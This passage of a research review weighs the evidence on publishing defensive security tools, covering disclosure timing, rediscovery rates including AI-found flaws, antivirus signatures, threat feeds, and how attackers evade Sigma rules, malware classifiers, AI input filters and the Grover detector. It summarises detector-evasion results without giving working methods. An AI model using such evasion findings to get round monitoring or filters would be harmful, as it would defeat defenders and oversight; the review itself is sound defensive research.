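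Full disclosure may have led to more successful break-ins even though the number of attempts stayed level, because an attack in the first week reaches fewer patched machines than the same attack six months later. On the other hand, the comparison makes full disclosure look worse than it is if people who find flaws go public mainly when a vendor ignores them, because those vendors were already slower to respond.

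Full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately target these busy periods, when security staff have to divide their time among many problems.

Some security companies buy details of flaws from independent researchers so that they can write filters against attacks on them. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of alerts to test whether such programmes help, since critics feared that the information would leak. They found that flaws disclosed this way were less likely to be exploited, that attackers made fewer attempts on them, and that the attacks spread less widely. Of the disclosure studies, this one comes closest to testing a tightly held detection tool, because a buyer's customers can have a filter before the public knows of the flaw. But the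 programmes also involve payment and private reporting, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the filters.

### Pressure on vendors

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also found that disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. The study combined records from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, with SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. An earlier version of the work found that vendors were even quicker to patch flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed.

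The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the same researchers' data as a curve of how long flaws went without a fix. This simple comparison did not match the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. Both findings can be right, because researchers may tend to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors may fix those first. Private reporting would then look faster in a simple plot whatever effect publicity has. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for severity, which makes it weaker than the honeypot finding that first attacks come sooner when a patch is available.

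Slow patching was common at the time. Bilge and Dumitras, who had worked together at the antivirus company Symantec, cited earlier studies. One found that Microsoft and Apple each had flaws that still had no patch 180 days after disclosure. Another found that only 65% of the flaws affecting a typical Windows user had a patch available on the day they were disclosed.

### Attacks before disclosure

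Keeping quiet about a flaw does not protect anyone from attackers who already know about it. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured how long attackers had been using flaws before they were disclosed. For publicly known flaws in Windows software, they listed the malware files that Symantec had linked to each one, then searched download records from 11 million customers' computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day.

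*Before We Knew It* identifies 18 flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that security analysts had not previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. These durations are lower bounds, because the records began in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed attacks through websites and attacks that did not use program files.

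For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. An exception was the flaw behind the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. After disclosure, the number of new malware files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, and Bilge and Dumitras put the growth in attack volume at up to 100,000-fold. Criminals often repackage one piece of malware as many different files, but the researchers doubted that this could account for so large a rise.

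Disclosure therefore replaced long attacks on a few victims with shorter attacks on many more. The few early victims may have mattered more, since the Stuxnet worm used one of the 18 flaws against industrial control systems. Disclosure also allowed the vendor to write a patch and antivirus companies to write signatures, and without it the hidden attacks would have continued. The study has no comparison group of flaws that attackers knew about but nobody disclosed, so it can't measure the net effect of disclosure. Its 18 cases also provide little evidence about flaws that attackers didn't already know about, where disclosure gives them new information.

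### What a published fix gives away

A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the program before and after the change. In open-source projects, the flaw can be exposed before users can install the fix, because developers often add the fix to the public code days or weeks before releasing it in an update.

In *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), Barth, Li and colleagues studied the public records of the Firefox 3 browser's development, during which programmers made 14,416 ordinary changes and 125 security fixes. They found that on 260 of 300 days, an outsider could immediately identify a new security fix from these records, although many people had assumed that the ordinary changes would hide the fixes.

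Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to disguise the descriptions of its fixes after outsiders used them in this way. Barth and colleagues tested how much perfect disguise would help. They trained a simple machine-learning program on past changes and had it pick the two most suspicious new ones each day. Over 229 days, an attacker who examined those changes would have known of an unreleased fix for an additional 148 days. Examining two random changes a day would have added more than two months.

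These were simulations, and the researchers did not test how hard it would be to turn a fix into a working attack. They chose Firefox because Mozilla publishes a reliable list of which changes fixed flaws. They expected similar results for other large projects but did not test any. Within those limits, the evidence against relying on disguise is strong, because even the random search succeeded.

Their remedy was to keep each fix in a private copy of the code, open only to trusted testers, and publish it with the update. Users lose almost nothing by the delay, since a fix in the public code does not protect anyone running the released browser. Outside programmers lose the chance to spot a faulty fix before it ships. For most projects that seems a small loss, and this is an unusually clear case in which publishing a defensive tool after a short delay is better than publishing it immediately.

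The other part of the patch gap begins when the update ships. Using earlier research on browser updates, Barth and colleagues estimated that the first 80% of Firefox 3 users took an average of 3.4 days to install an update. Uptake slowed sharply after about ten days and levelled off at around 80%. The remaining fifth stayed exposed to a flaw whose fix anyone could read, even though the browser updated itself.

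### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret helps most when nobody else is likely to find it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of bug hunting in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, applies the same reasoning to bug reports. A report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would exploit the flaw before another friendly researcher reported it. Rediscovery rates are also the closest measure of what Shevlane and Dafoe called counterfactual possession.

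In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment examined Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Just under 8% of the flaws were credited to more than one finder, a figure based on only 14 cases.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The first version of the paper, three months earlier, had overstated the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points because it counted duplicates generated by Google's automated testing, and several reports from one person, as separate discoveries.

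For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People may tend to find the same flaw at around the same time, perhaps because a new technique or new code led them to it. The timing also reflects that vendors fix reported flaws, after which nobody can find them again. Measured rediscovery rates therefore understate how often others would have found a flaw that the first finder had kept secret.

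*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, analyzes more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of unpatched flaws, from a private group that kept them secret. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the rate was 0.87% after 90 days, the usual disclosure deadline for privately reported flaws, and 40% after 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last.

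The RAND figures are limited evidence that keeping a flaw secret for a few months carries little risk, because they count only rediscoveries that become public. A foreign intelligence agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret would not appear in the count. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point, noting that how often flaws become public is not quite the question that most concerns critics, and described the data as small and possibly unusual. Flashpoint, a security company, objected that a proper analysis needs the date when the second finder discovered the flaw, and RAND probably had only the date when it became public. Ablon and Bogart themselves raised the possibility that private exploit makers look for different flaws from the researchers who report what they find.

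AI tools may have changed these rates a great deal. In April 2026 Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, who works on security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that most of the reports were correct and that the list was now receiving duplicates daily, which had never happened before. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that about a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba had been reported more than once.

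| Flaws counted | Period | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Microsoft security bulletins | 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | Up to 2017 | 12.7% |
| Flaws behind one group's private exploits | 2002–2016 | 5.7% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Valid security bugs in Samba | 2026 | About a third |

If a group held 100 flaws for 90 days, outsiders would disclose about one of them at RAND's rate, while other people would find about 33 at Samba's rate. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Samba's is a maintainer's rough estimate for one project and covers bugs that people were willing to report. BUSBY's flaws may also have been unusually hard to find. Even so, there is good reason to expect more rediscovery now, because many people are asking similar models similar questions about the same popular software,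 and the models are likely to give overlapping answers.

### Counts and deadlines in 2026

The number of known flaws has grown quickly. By mid-May 2026, disclosures were up 563% for the year to date for Chrome and 170% for Apache projects, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by Cyber Daily. Mozilla, HPE and F5 reported similar figures. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thought new AI models had helped vendors and researchers find and fix flaws they would otherwise have missed.

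Garrity also checked whether attackers exploited flaws found with AI more often than others. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 he identified from the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, which matched the rate for all flaws. CyberScoop concluded that fears that AI-discovered flaws would fuel more attacks were unfounded so far. With so few cases, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers have had little time to exploit recently disclosed flaws. The count also leaves out most of what AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* noted that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had been published in the standard catalogue of flaws.

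If the number of disclosed flaws doubles and attackers still exploit 1.3% of them, they exploit twice as many flaws. Defenders have to pick out the roughly 13 dangerous flaws in every 1,000. Still, publishing an average patch does little harm, since attackers ignore nearly all of the flaws that patches reveal.

Organisations already had little time to patch the few flaws that attackers want. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the exploited flaws in their data from 2008 to 2011 were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. Those figures describe skilled people working without AI, and Bagnall warned that language models now make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or even from an announcement. If he is right, organisations have fewer days to install a patch than the older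 studies imply.

Some open-source developers have begun to question whether it still makes sense to handle flaws privately. In the discussion that Bagnall joined on an open-source security mailing list, one contributor argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. An embargo, during which a small group prepares the fix in private, would then delay the warning to users without keeping the flaw secret from attackers. Another contributor supported this, noting that independent groups were reporting the same flaws before embargoes ended.

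Bagnall responded with an argument for coordinating fixes, if not disclosure. If attackers can quickly build an exploit from the first patch they see, users of every product patched later are at risk from that moment, which makes it more important for vendors to release together. Both arguments can hold, in which case the embargo could shrink to the time vendors need to prepare a joint release. This is a proposal from a mailing list, and neither side offered data beyond the count of duplicates.

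### From patches to rules and agents

All the favourable evidence on disclosure depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw. Attacks decline after a flaw is published because users install patches, but attackers who know what a detection rule covers keep their advantage until someone rewrites the rule. Mitra and Ransbotham observed attacks ending early, but this is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a rule becomes public. Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software flaws and AI suggests the same is true of filters on an AI model's inputs.

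The patch data is a better guide for the many rules that detect attacks on a particular flaw that is already public. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, so they learn little from the rule beyond how defenders are looking for them, and the rule gives some protection to organisations that have not yet installed the fix. It stays useful for about as long as the patch gap. On this evidence, publishing such a rule with the patch looks sensible, especially for slow-moving users like the fifth of Firefox users who did not update. Rules that describe an attacker's general habits have no patch to replace them and stand to lose more from publication.

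For agents that find flaws, the data is more relevant to sharing their findings than to sharing the agents themselves. If other people are finding a third of the same bugs, a company that keeps its agent's findings quiet for months gains little and leaves users exposed to anyone who has found the same bug. The case for sharing the agent is less clear. More users would find and report more flaws, but the kernel developers have already had to bring in extra maintainers to handle reports. Mitra and Ransbotham found that disclosure helps attackers most when defenders are busiest, so a widely shared agent could make things worse for a while if it produced reports faster than volunteers could write patches. An agent that also wrote and tested patches would ease that problem, but users would still have to install them.

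## Antivirus signatures and detection rules in everyday use

Since the 1980s, most antivirus companies have chosen not to publish their signatures, shipping them to customers in a form that outsiders cannot easily read. Their experience is more relevant to detection rules than the patch data is. Most of the evidence comes from criminal cases and studies of threat data, the lists of addresses and files that security companies link to attacks. There is much less evidence on rules that describe behaviour.

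### Secret signatures in products anyone can buy

Anyone who buys an antivirus product can watch which files it blocks, so attackers can learn its verdicts without reading the signatures.

Security staff often want to check a suspicious file with many antivirus products at once. VirusTotal, a popular website for this, runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus scanners and reports how many flag it as malicious (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019, *Reading the Tea leaves*). Legitimate services of this kind tell users that they share data about uploaded files with antivirus companies, so a criminal who tests new malware there risks giving it to the people who write the signatures.

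Underground services offered the same check without that risk. One of them, Scan4you, led to a jury trial in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Ruslans Bondars of Riga ran it from at least 2009 until 2016. Hackers paid to find out whether antivirus products would detect their malware, and the service promised not to share anything with antivirus companies. It had at least thousands of users. One user tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another used the service while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses.

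The court found a total loss of $20.5 billion when it sentenced Bondars in 2018. This figure is a poor measure of how much the testing added to the losses, because some of the malware would probably have got past antivirus products anyway.

Demand for such services continued after Scan4you ended. In May 2025 the Dutch police, working with the US and Finnish authorities, closed AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest services of its kind in the world. US authorities seized four web domains and a server on 27 May. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators had bought services from the sites undercover, and court documents alleged that the services were linked to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files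 and demand payment. No court had tested those allegations when the office announced the seizures.

The two cases are good evidence that keeping signatures secret did not stop attackers from finding out what antivirus products detect, since thousands of customers paid for that information for years. They don't show how many attacks succeeded or failed because of testing, and police and prosecutors have reason to stress the importance of the services they close.

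Secrecy still made things harder for attackers. They had to pay and trust a service that police could infiltrate, and they learned only whether a product had detected a file. From the text of a signature, they could also have learned why. The Dutch police set up a fake AVCheck login page to warn off users and gathered evidence on the people who ran and used the site. Police would not have that opportunity with attackers who quietly download a public rule.

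### How publishers release their rules

Publishers of signatures and detection rules share them in very different ways, sometimes within one company. Talos, Cisco's security research group, maintains both ClamAV, a free antivirus program with public signatures, and the rules for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks.

| Collection | What its rules match | Who can read them, and when |
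|---|---|---|
| Most commercial antivirus products | Files and program behaviour | The maker, although every customer's computer uses them |
| ClamAV | Mainly files | Anyone, at once |
| Snort's subscriber rules | Network traffic | Paying subscribers at once, free registered users after 30 days |
| Sigma | Log entries | Anyone, at once |
| Elastic's detection rules | Activity on computers and in cloud services | Anyone, at once |

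ClamAV has several million signatures, Sigma has more than 3,000 rules, and Elastic, a search and security software company, has well over a thousand. These counts don't measure how much protection each collection provides, because many ClamAV signatures match a single file, while one Sigma rule can cover a technique that appears in hundreds of different attacks.

According to a contributor to the online forum thread *Suricata & paid Snort subscription rules*, Snort's subscribers get a new rule as soon as it is ready, and free users get it 30 days later. Some rules never reach free users. Snort said in a licence notice that this was because it would distribute rules from a new source only to subscribers.

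The delay is a weak defence against attackers who want to read the rules. In December 2018, Snort (2018) offered personal subscriptions from $29 a year. Snort also publishes the titles of new rules. Its *Talos Rules 2026-01-15* (2026) lists a rule for an attack on Gogs, a program for hosting source code, so anyone could see that Talos had written one. The list also shows that the rule is off by default, so even a subscriber gets no protection from it until someone turns it on. The delay makes more sense as a way to pay for writing the rules, and the licence notice does not mention attackers.

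Free users may lose most of a rule's value during those 30 days. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a company that monitors other organisations' networks, whose detection rules set off most of their alerts in the first week after it wrote them. If Snort's rules follow the same pattern, free users get them after the busiest period. The patch data also suggests a loss of value for rules that cover a newly disclosed flaw, because attacks on such flaws often begin within a month.

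Sigma and Elastic accept that attackers will read their rules from the start. Sigma has little choice, since people must be able to read a rule to convert it for their own product. Elastic publishes the rules of a product it sells, so both customers and attackers can read them to find out what the product will miss.

### Threat feeds that barely overlap

Many organisations also subscribe to threat intelligence, which is information about attackers that defenders can use to adjust their protection. Its simplest form is a feed of indicators, such as the internet addresses, website names and file fingerprints that investigators have seen in attacks. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes.

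Some threat intelligence feeds are free, but the leading paid ones cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Their vendors usually vet customers so that attackers cannot easily find out they have been detected. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access to two of these paid feeds through an organisation that subscribed to both. They collected 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 and compared the two vendors' entries for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track.

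On average, the vendors had 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the website names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints in common. The greatest overlap for any group was 21%. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators also appeared in any of four large free feeds. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average more than a month behind the other, although this result rests on only a few dozen cases. The researchers counted two entries as a match even if they appeared almost a year apart, so the real overlap was probably no higher. They could not name the vendors, which makes the result hard for others to check.

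Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader collection of 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints, covering December 2017 to July 2018. Of the listed addresses that scan the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords and above 97% for the other four categories. A comparison with 2016 data gave much the same result.

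They also measured how much the scanning feeds missed, using a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses where unexpected traffic is easy to see. In three months it recorded over 20 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Many of those scanners were small, but the feeds still listed only about 10% of the ones that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

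These figures suggest that keeping a feed private loses a lot of coverage. If two leading vendors share 4% of their entries on the same group, each vendor's customers lack nearly all the entries that the other's customers could use to block that group. In the earlier coverage example, publishing a tool helps most when few organisations have it, as is the case here.

But pooling the feeds would also pool their mistakes. Li and colleagues found feeds that listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, and an organisation that blocked every listed address would have cut its own staff off from those services. The 14 security professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2019 preferred small, carefully checked feeds because they saved analysts' time, and few worried about what those feeds missed. More data helps only organisations with people to deal with the alerts.

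Open sharing probably helps most against new threats. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members published a free list of malicious websites. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, found that existing services already covered 58.4% of the listed sites when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those that exploited interest in the pandemic.

Vendors also share little of what they find. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking test files to 30 security vendors and tracked what happened to the information inside them. Two thirds of the vendors analysed the files, but only 17% passed on what they had extracted, and only two helped get the related web addresses shut down. Sharing delays of hours to days lengthened the time to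 a block or shutdown by up to 20%. When information did spread, somebody almost always acted on it. Vendors might share more about a serious attack than about harmless test files.

Shared threat feeds contain very few detection rules. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied data that organisations exchanged in STIX, a standard format for threat information, and found that only 0.09% of the indicator entries included a rule for detecting an attack. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in the feeds no later than on VirusTotal, while malware signatures arrived much more slowly. Measurements of these feeds are therefore strong evidence about lists of addresses and files, but weak evidence about collections of detection rules like Sigma.

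### How quickly entries go stale

Both open and closed threat data can arrive too late. Bouwman and colleagues' 2025 paper tested whether attackers abandon an address or file after a vendor lists it. US officials have argued that publishing such information "imposes costs" on hostile states by forcing them to replace what they use.

The researchers took about 236 million indicators from two leading vendors. A partner organisation searched for them in a year of traffic records from several government networks, ending in September 2024. The researchers then looked at matches from 50 days before to 50 days after each indicator's publication, which here means its delivery to paying customers. About 248,000 indicators had a match in that window.

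For 81% of those indicators, the last match came before publication. Customers could use them to search old records for signs of a break-in, but had no current activity to block. Activity for the vendor that supplied nearly all the matches peaked about 30 days before publication. All the activity came after customers had the indicator in only 1.2% of cases.

Publication may still have had a small effect. An indicator's chance of a match on any given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. But activity was already falling, and publication explained only about 8% of the variation over time. Bouwman and colleagues acknowledged that proving cause and effect would require publishing a random selection of indicators and withholding the rest. They also could not check whether each match was a real attack, and government networks probably attract more spies and fewer thieves than a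 shop's network.

The researchers offered two possible explanations for these results. Attackers may change addresses on their own schedule, in which case publication does little, or they may change them early because they expect somebody to publish them. The researchers cite an earlier study of spam, which found that after years of constant blocking, spammers used 66% of their abusive addresses for a single day. If attackers are reacting to the general threat of publication, they lose time and money even when each entry is useless, and organisations that don't pay for any feed benefit too.

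On either reading, there is little reason to keep an entry secret once its target is no longer active. Wider release would let more organisations search their old records, and attackers would learn only that somebody had noticed a server they had already left. Newly registered website names may be an exception. For 92 of these, the median last match came 28 days after publication, so how quickly and how widely they are released matters more. The sample is small, and it doesn't show whether attackers would have left sooner if the list had been public.

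### The pyramid of pain

Indicators go out of date quickly because attackers can easily replace them. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco created a "pyramid of pain", which ranks the things a defender can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* describes the levels. File fingerprints are at the bottom, followed by internet addresses, website names, traces that an attack leaves on a network or computer, and the attacker's tools. Tactics, techniques and procedures, the ways an attacker works, are at the top. Bianco rated fingerprints "trivial" to change and the top level "tough".

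A fingerprint fails when anything in the file changes, so a criminal can keep producing files that no existing fingerprint matches. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, according to *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Nobody could write that many fingerprints by hand, and most of them would be of little use a week later.

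Behaviour is harder to change. A thief who wants the passwords saved on a computer has to read them from where they are stored, whatever program he uses, so a rule that watches for unusual access to that place can catch tools that nobody has seen before. If he has no other way to reach the passwords, reading the rule does not help him avoid it, and the rule comes close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. Most behavioural rules are weaker, because they describe one common way of doing something and the attacker may know another.

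The pyramid began as a practitioner's judgement, and only its lower half has been tested against much data. In Bouwman and colleagues' 2025 data, internet addresses were last active a median of 27 days before publication and website names 19 days before, so the names lasted longer, as Bianco would have predicted. File fingerprints seemed to last longest, with their final matches two or three days before publication, but there were fewer than 800 of them, and the researchers attributed the difference to the vendors' habits. The data included no behavioural rules, so it cannot show whether those last longer than the other types.

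MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has tried to turn the idea into a working method through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents the method as a way to make detections both robust and accurate. These goals can conflict because system administrators use many of the same commands as intruders, so a rule broad enough to survive an attacker's changes may also flag ordinary work. A fingerprint rarely does, so a security team short of time may reasonably choose this narrower rule even though it will stop working sooner.

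### Public rules as a checklist

Critics of public rules worry that attackers will go through a collection before an operation and change whatever it would flag. The concern is plausible because the rules are free and their text explains what triggers an alert, which a product's verdict alone does not. The danger is greatest for an organisation that relies entirely on one public collection, because an attacker who has prepared for that collection has prepared for every rule the organisation uses.

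Publishing a detection rule helps attackers less if the rule already ships in a product, because they can buy the product and test against it, or pay someone else to do so, as thousands did with Scan4you. The argument that published rules give attackers a checklist of what to avoid is much stronger for rules that an organisation wrote for its own network and never shared.

Supporters of public rules reply that every change takes attackers effort, especially near the top of the pyramid. The 2025 data modestly supports this for addresses and files. For behavioural rules it remains a reasonable opinion. Laboratory tests of how attackers respond to public rules are a more direct way to examine it.

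They also reply that public rules reach organisations that no vendor serves. The prices are good evidence that many organisations cannot afford the best paid services. In the 2020 study by Bouwman and colleagues, a manager at a Japanese research institute said that open sources should be enough for a medium-sized company's security team. That is one person's view, but the study also found that paid vendors were no faster than the free feeds in the few cases where the two could be compared.

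Publishing detection rules removes the licence fee, but small organisations still need people to run them. A team leader at a bank told the same researchers that a threat intelligence team of six or seven people cost about €1 million to €1.5 million a year, including its tools, while a single feed cost €115,000 to €135,000. A small clinic has no such team, so public rules will probably help it only if they come switched on in a product it already has, or if it hires a company to watch its network.

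None of these studies compared break-ins at similar organisations that did and did not use public rules, and none recorded how often attackers read the rules. Both sides therefore rely on practitioners' experience to argue the central point of the checklist dispute.

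## Experiments on attackers who know the defence

Researchers can measure what an attacker would gain by reading public detection rules, even though nobody knows how many attackers read them. Most experiments test only attackers who know the defence. These show how badly a defence can fail, but measuring how much of the failure comes from publication requires comparing attackers who know the defence with attackers who don't.

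### Public rules

The most useful study of a rule collection is *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), which examined all 292 Sigma rules that check the record Windows makes when a program starts. These made up 41% of the Sigma collection in February 2021. For each rule, the researchers carried out the action it describes on a Windows 10 computer and checked that the rule flagged it. They then looked for a way to do exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one.

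| Outcome | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bypass | 110 | 38% |
| Partial bypass | 19 | 7% |
| Possible bypass, not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule already faulty | 12 | 4% |
| No bypass found | 100 | 34% |

The researchers used simple changes to get past 129 rules (44%), at least in part. The true share may be higher, because they lacked the software or time to check the 51 unconfirmed cases. They did not think rewriting the rules would solve the problem, since no rule can list every variation of an attack.

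An intruder who has never seen a rule may also evade it by doing something slightly differently. The researchers did not test how often uninformed attackers do this, so the 44% does not measure the harm from publication.

The figure also treats each rule separately. Suppose an intruder has to take five steps, each watched by a different rule. If the intruder can get past 44% of rules, and these five are a random selection, the chance of getting past all five is under 2%. But an intruder who has read the collection would prefer steps with weak rules.

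Openness also helped the defenders in this case. The researchers found 12 rules that did not detect what their writers intended. Sigma's contributors had already fixed or removed some of these, and they corrected four more after hearing from the researchers.

Uetz and colleagues then built a second detector, AMIDES, to catch attacks that the rules miss. It learns from the rules and from an organisation's records of ordinary activity, and it flags events that resemble a rule without matching it. They tested it on 155 million log entries from a network with more than 50,000 users, together with 512 bypasses they had written. AMIDES caught 70% of the bypasses and raised no false alerts. The log entries came from machines that mostly ran a web browser and a few related programs, so AMIDES might raise false alerts in an office that uses more varied software.

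The researchers published AMIDES as free software, so an attacker can read the program. But each organisation trains it on its own records, which the attacker cannot download and which work a little like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. How well this protects the detector is unknown, because the researchers wrote the 512 bypasses to evade the rules, not AMIDES.

### Full knowledge against verdicts alone

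Many security products also use malware classifiers, machine-learning models that judge whether a file is harmful. Researchers who test them usually specify how much the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its judgements. One with less may know how the model works and train a substitute on similar data, or may only be able to submit files and see the results. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes full knowledge as unlikely in practice but useful for setting an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do.

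Attackers do worse when they have less information about the defence. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the simulated attacker saw only the malware detector's yes-or-no verdict and succeeded much less often than attackers in earlier work who had more information.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on one Windows detector that its makers update as malware changes. The attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, and the attacker who could only submit files and see a score succeeded 13% of the time. They then retrained the detector on examples of each attack, which cut the success rates to as little as 3.2% with full knowledge and 5.1% with scores alone.

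The gap between 100% and 13% exaggerates the effect of knowledge, because the two attackers also had different tasks. The fully informed attacker altered the numbers that the classifier calculates from a file, and there may be no working program that would produce those numbers. The other attacker had to produce files that still ran. But that attacker could see the classifier's score, which is more helpful than a bare verdict, so an attacker limited to verdicts would probably have managed less than 13%.

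Protection against one kind of attacker did not carry over to the other, which matters more for release decisions. A maker who keeps the parameters secret can concentrate on attackers who submit files, while one who publishes them has to prepare for both kinds. In this study, one version with extra training took about 77 times as long to train as the original and detected far less malware.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies the same distinction to Gmail's scanning of attachments. Attacks with full access to the model were extremely effective, although such access is a strong assumption. The paper compares the model's parameters to a cipher's secret key, but warns that keeping them secret does not stop every attack.

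The comparison suggests a compromise: a maker could publish a classifier's design but keep its parameters secret, and retrain it if they leak. This is less secure than a cipher, though, because someone who knows how a classifier works can train a rough copy.

Experiments that show the attacker the tool's verdicts usually let the attacker submit as many files as the method needs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises this assumption. It reviews four case studies of attacks on machine-learning systems and finds that the three involving a service open to public queries do not discuss ordinary precautions such as monitoring and logging. The laboratory figures therefore apply to a product that attackers can buy and test at home, but they probably overstate the danger to a monitored service.

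Attack success rates can also make a detector look better than it is. *More Is Never Less* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the detector had caught the malware before the attacker changed it. This definition is sensible, but a detector that misses most malware to begin with can score well on it. Some detectors in the study caught so few samples a month that the paper treats a common version of the measure as too unstable to use.

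*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven of nine then-recent defences for earlier machine-learning models. In published tests that assume an attacker who adapts to the defence, filters on AI models' inputs also give much weaker protection than the original papers reported.

### The Grover detector

Grover, a model that a University of Washington team released in 2019, can both write and detect fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained several detectors, including Grover, on genuine news and 5,000 articles that Grover had written. Grover told the two apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector and 50% for guessing.

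The team also tried an attacker who used the detector as a filter, discarding any article it recognised as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reported that the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them, and they compared this training to a vaccine. They saw the result as a reason against making detectors freely available. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023) puts more emphasis on the detector's recovery after training, describing the attacker's advantage as temporary.

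How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the defender can collect examples. Zellers and colleagues pointed out that a website gets examples when it blocks an account, but has few from new accounts. In their experiments, a detector trained on only a few articles from the largest version of Grover was close to guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%, still well short of 92%. If the maker publishes each retrained detector, the attacker can filter against the new version too, and the defender has to start collecting again.

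Filtering needs only the detector's verdicts, so keeping the model private does not prevent it if anyone can submit unlimited text. Grover had a public web demonstration. A service that requires accounts and limits the number of checks would make filtering slower and easier to notice. For this kind of detector, the experiment supports publishing the research and an early version while offering the current version through such a service. This would disadvantage people who cannot send their documents to an outside company or who want to examine the detector themselves.

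In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued for openness. He thought Grover was not good enough to do serious damage, and that an attacker with money could train something better, since the largest version had cost only $35,000. He also argued that researchers needed the model itself to build defences. The team published the smaller versions at once and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking their applications. Zellers found the checks slow and disliked that his team had made up the rules alone. Several months later, the team published the largest version.

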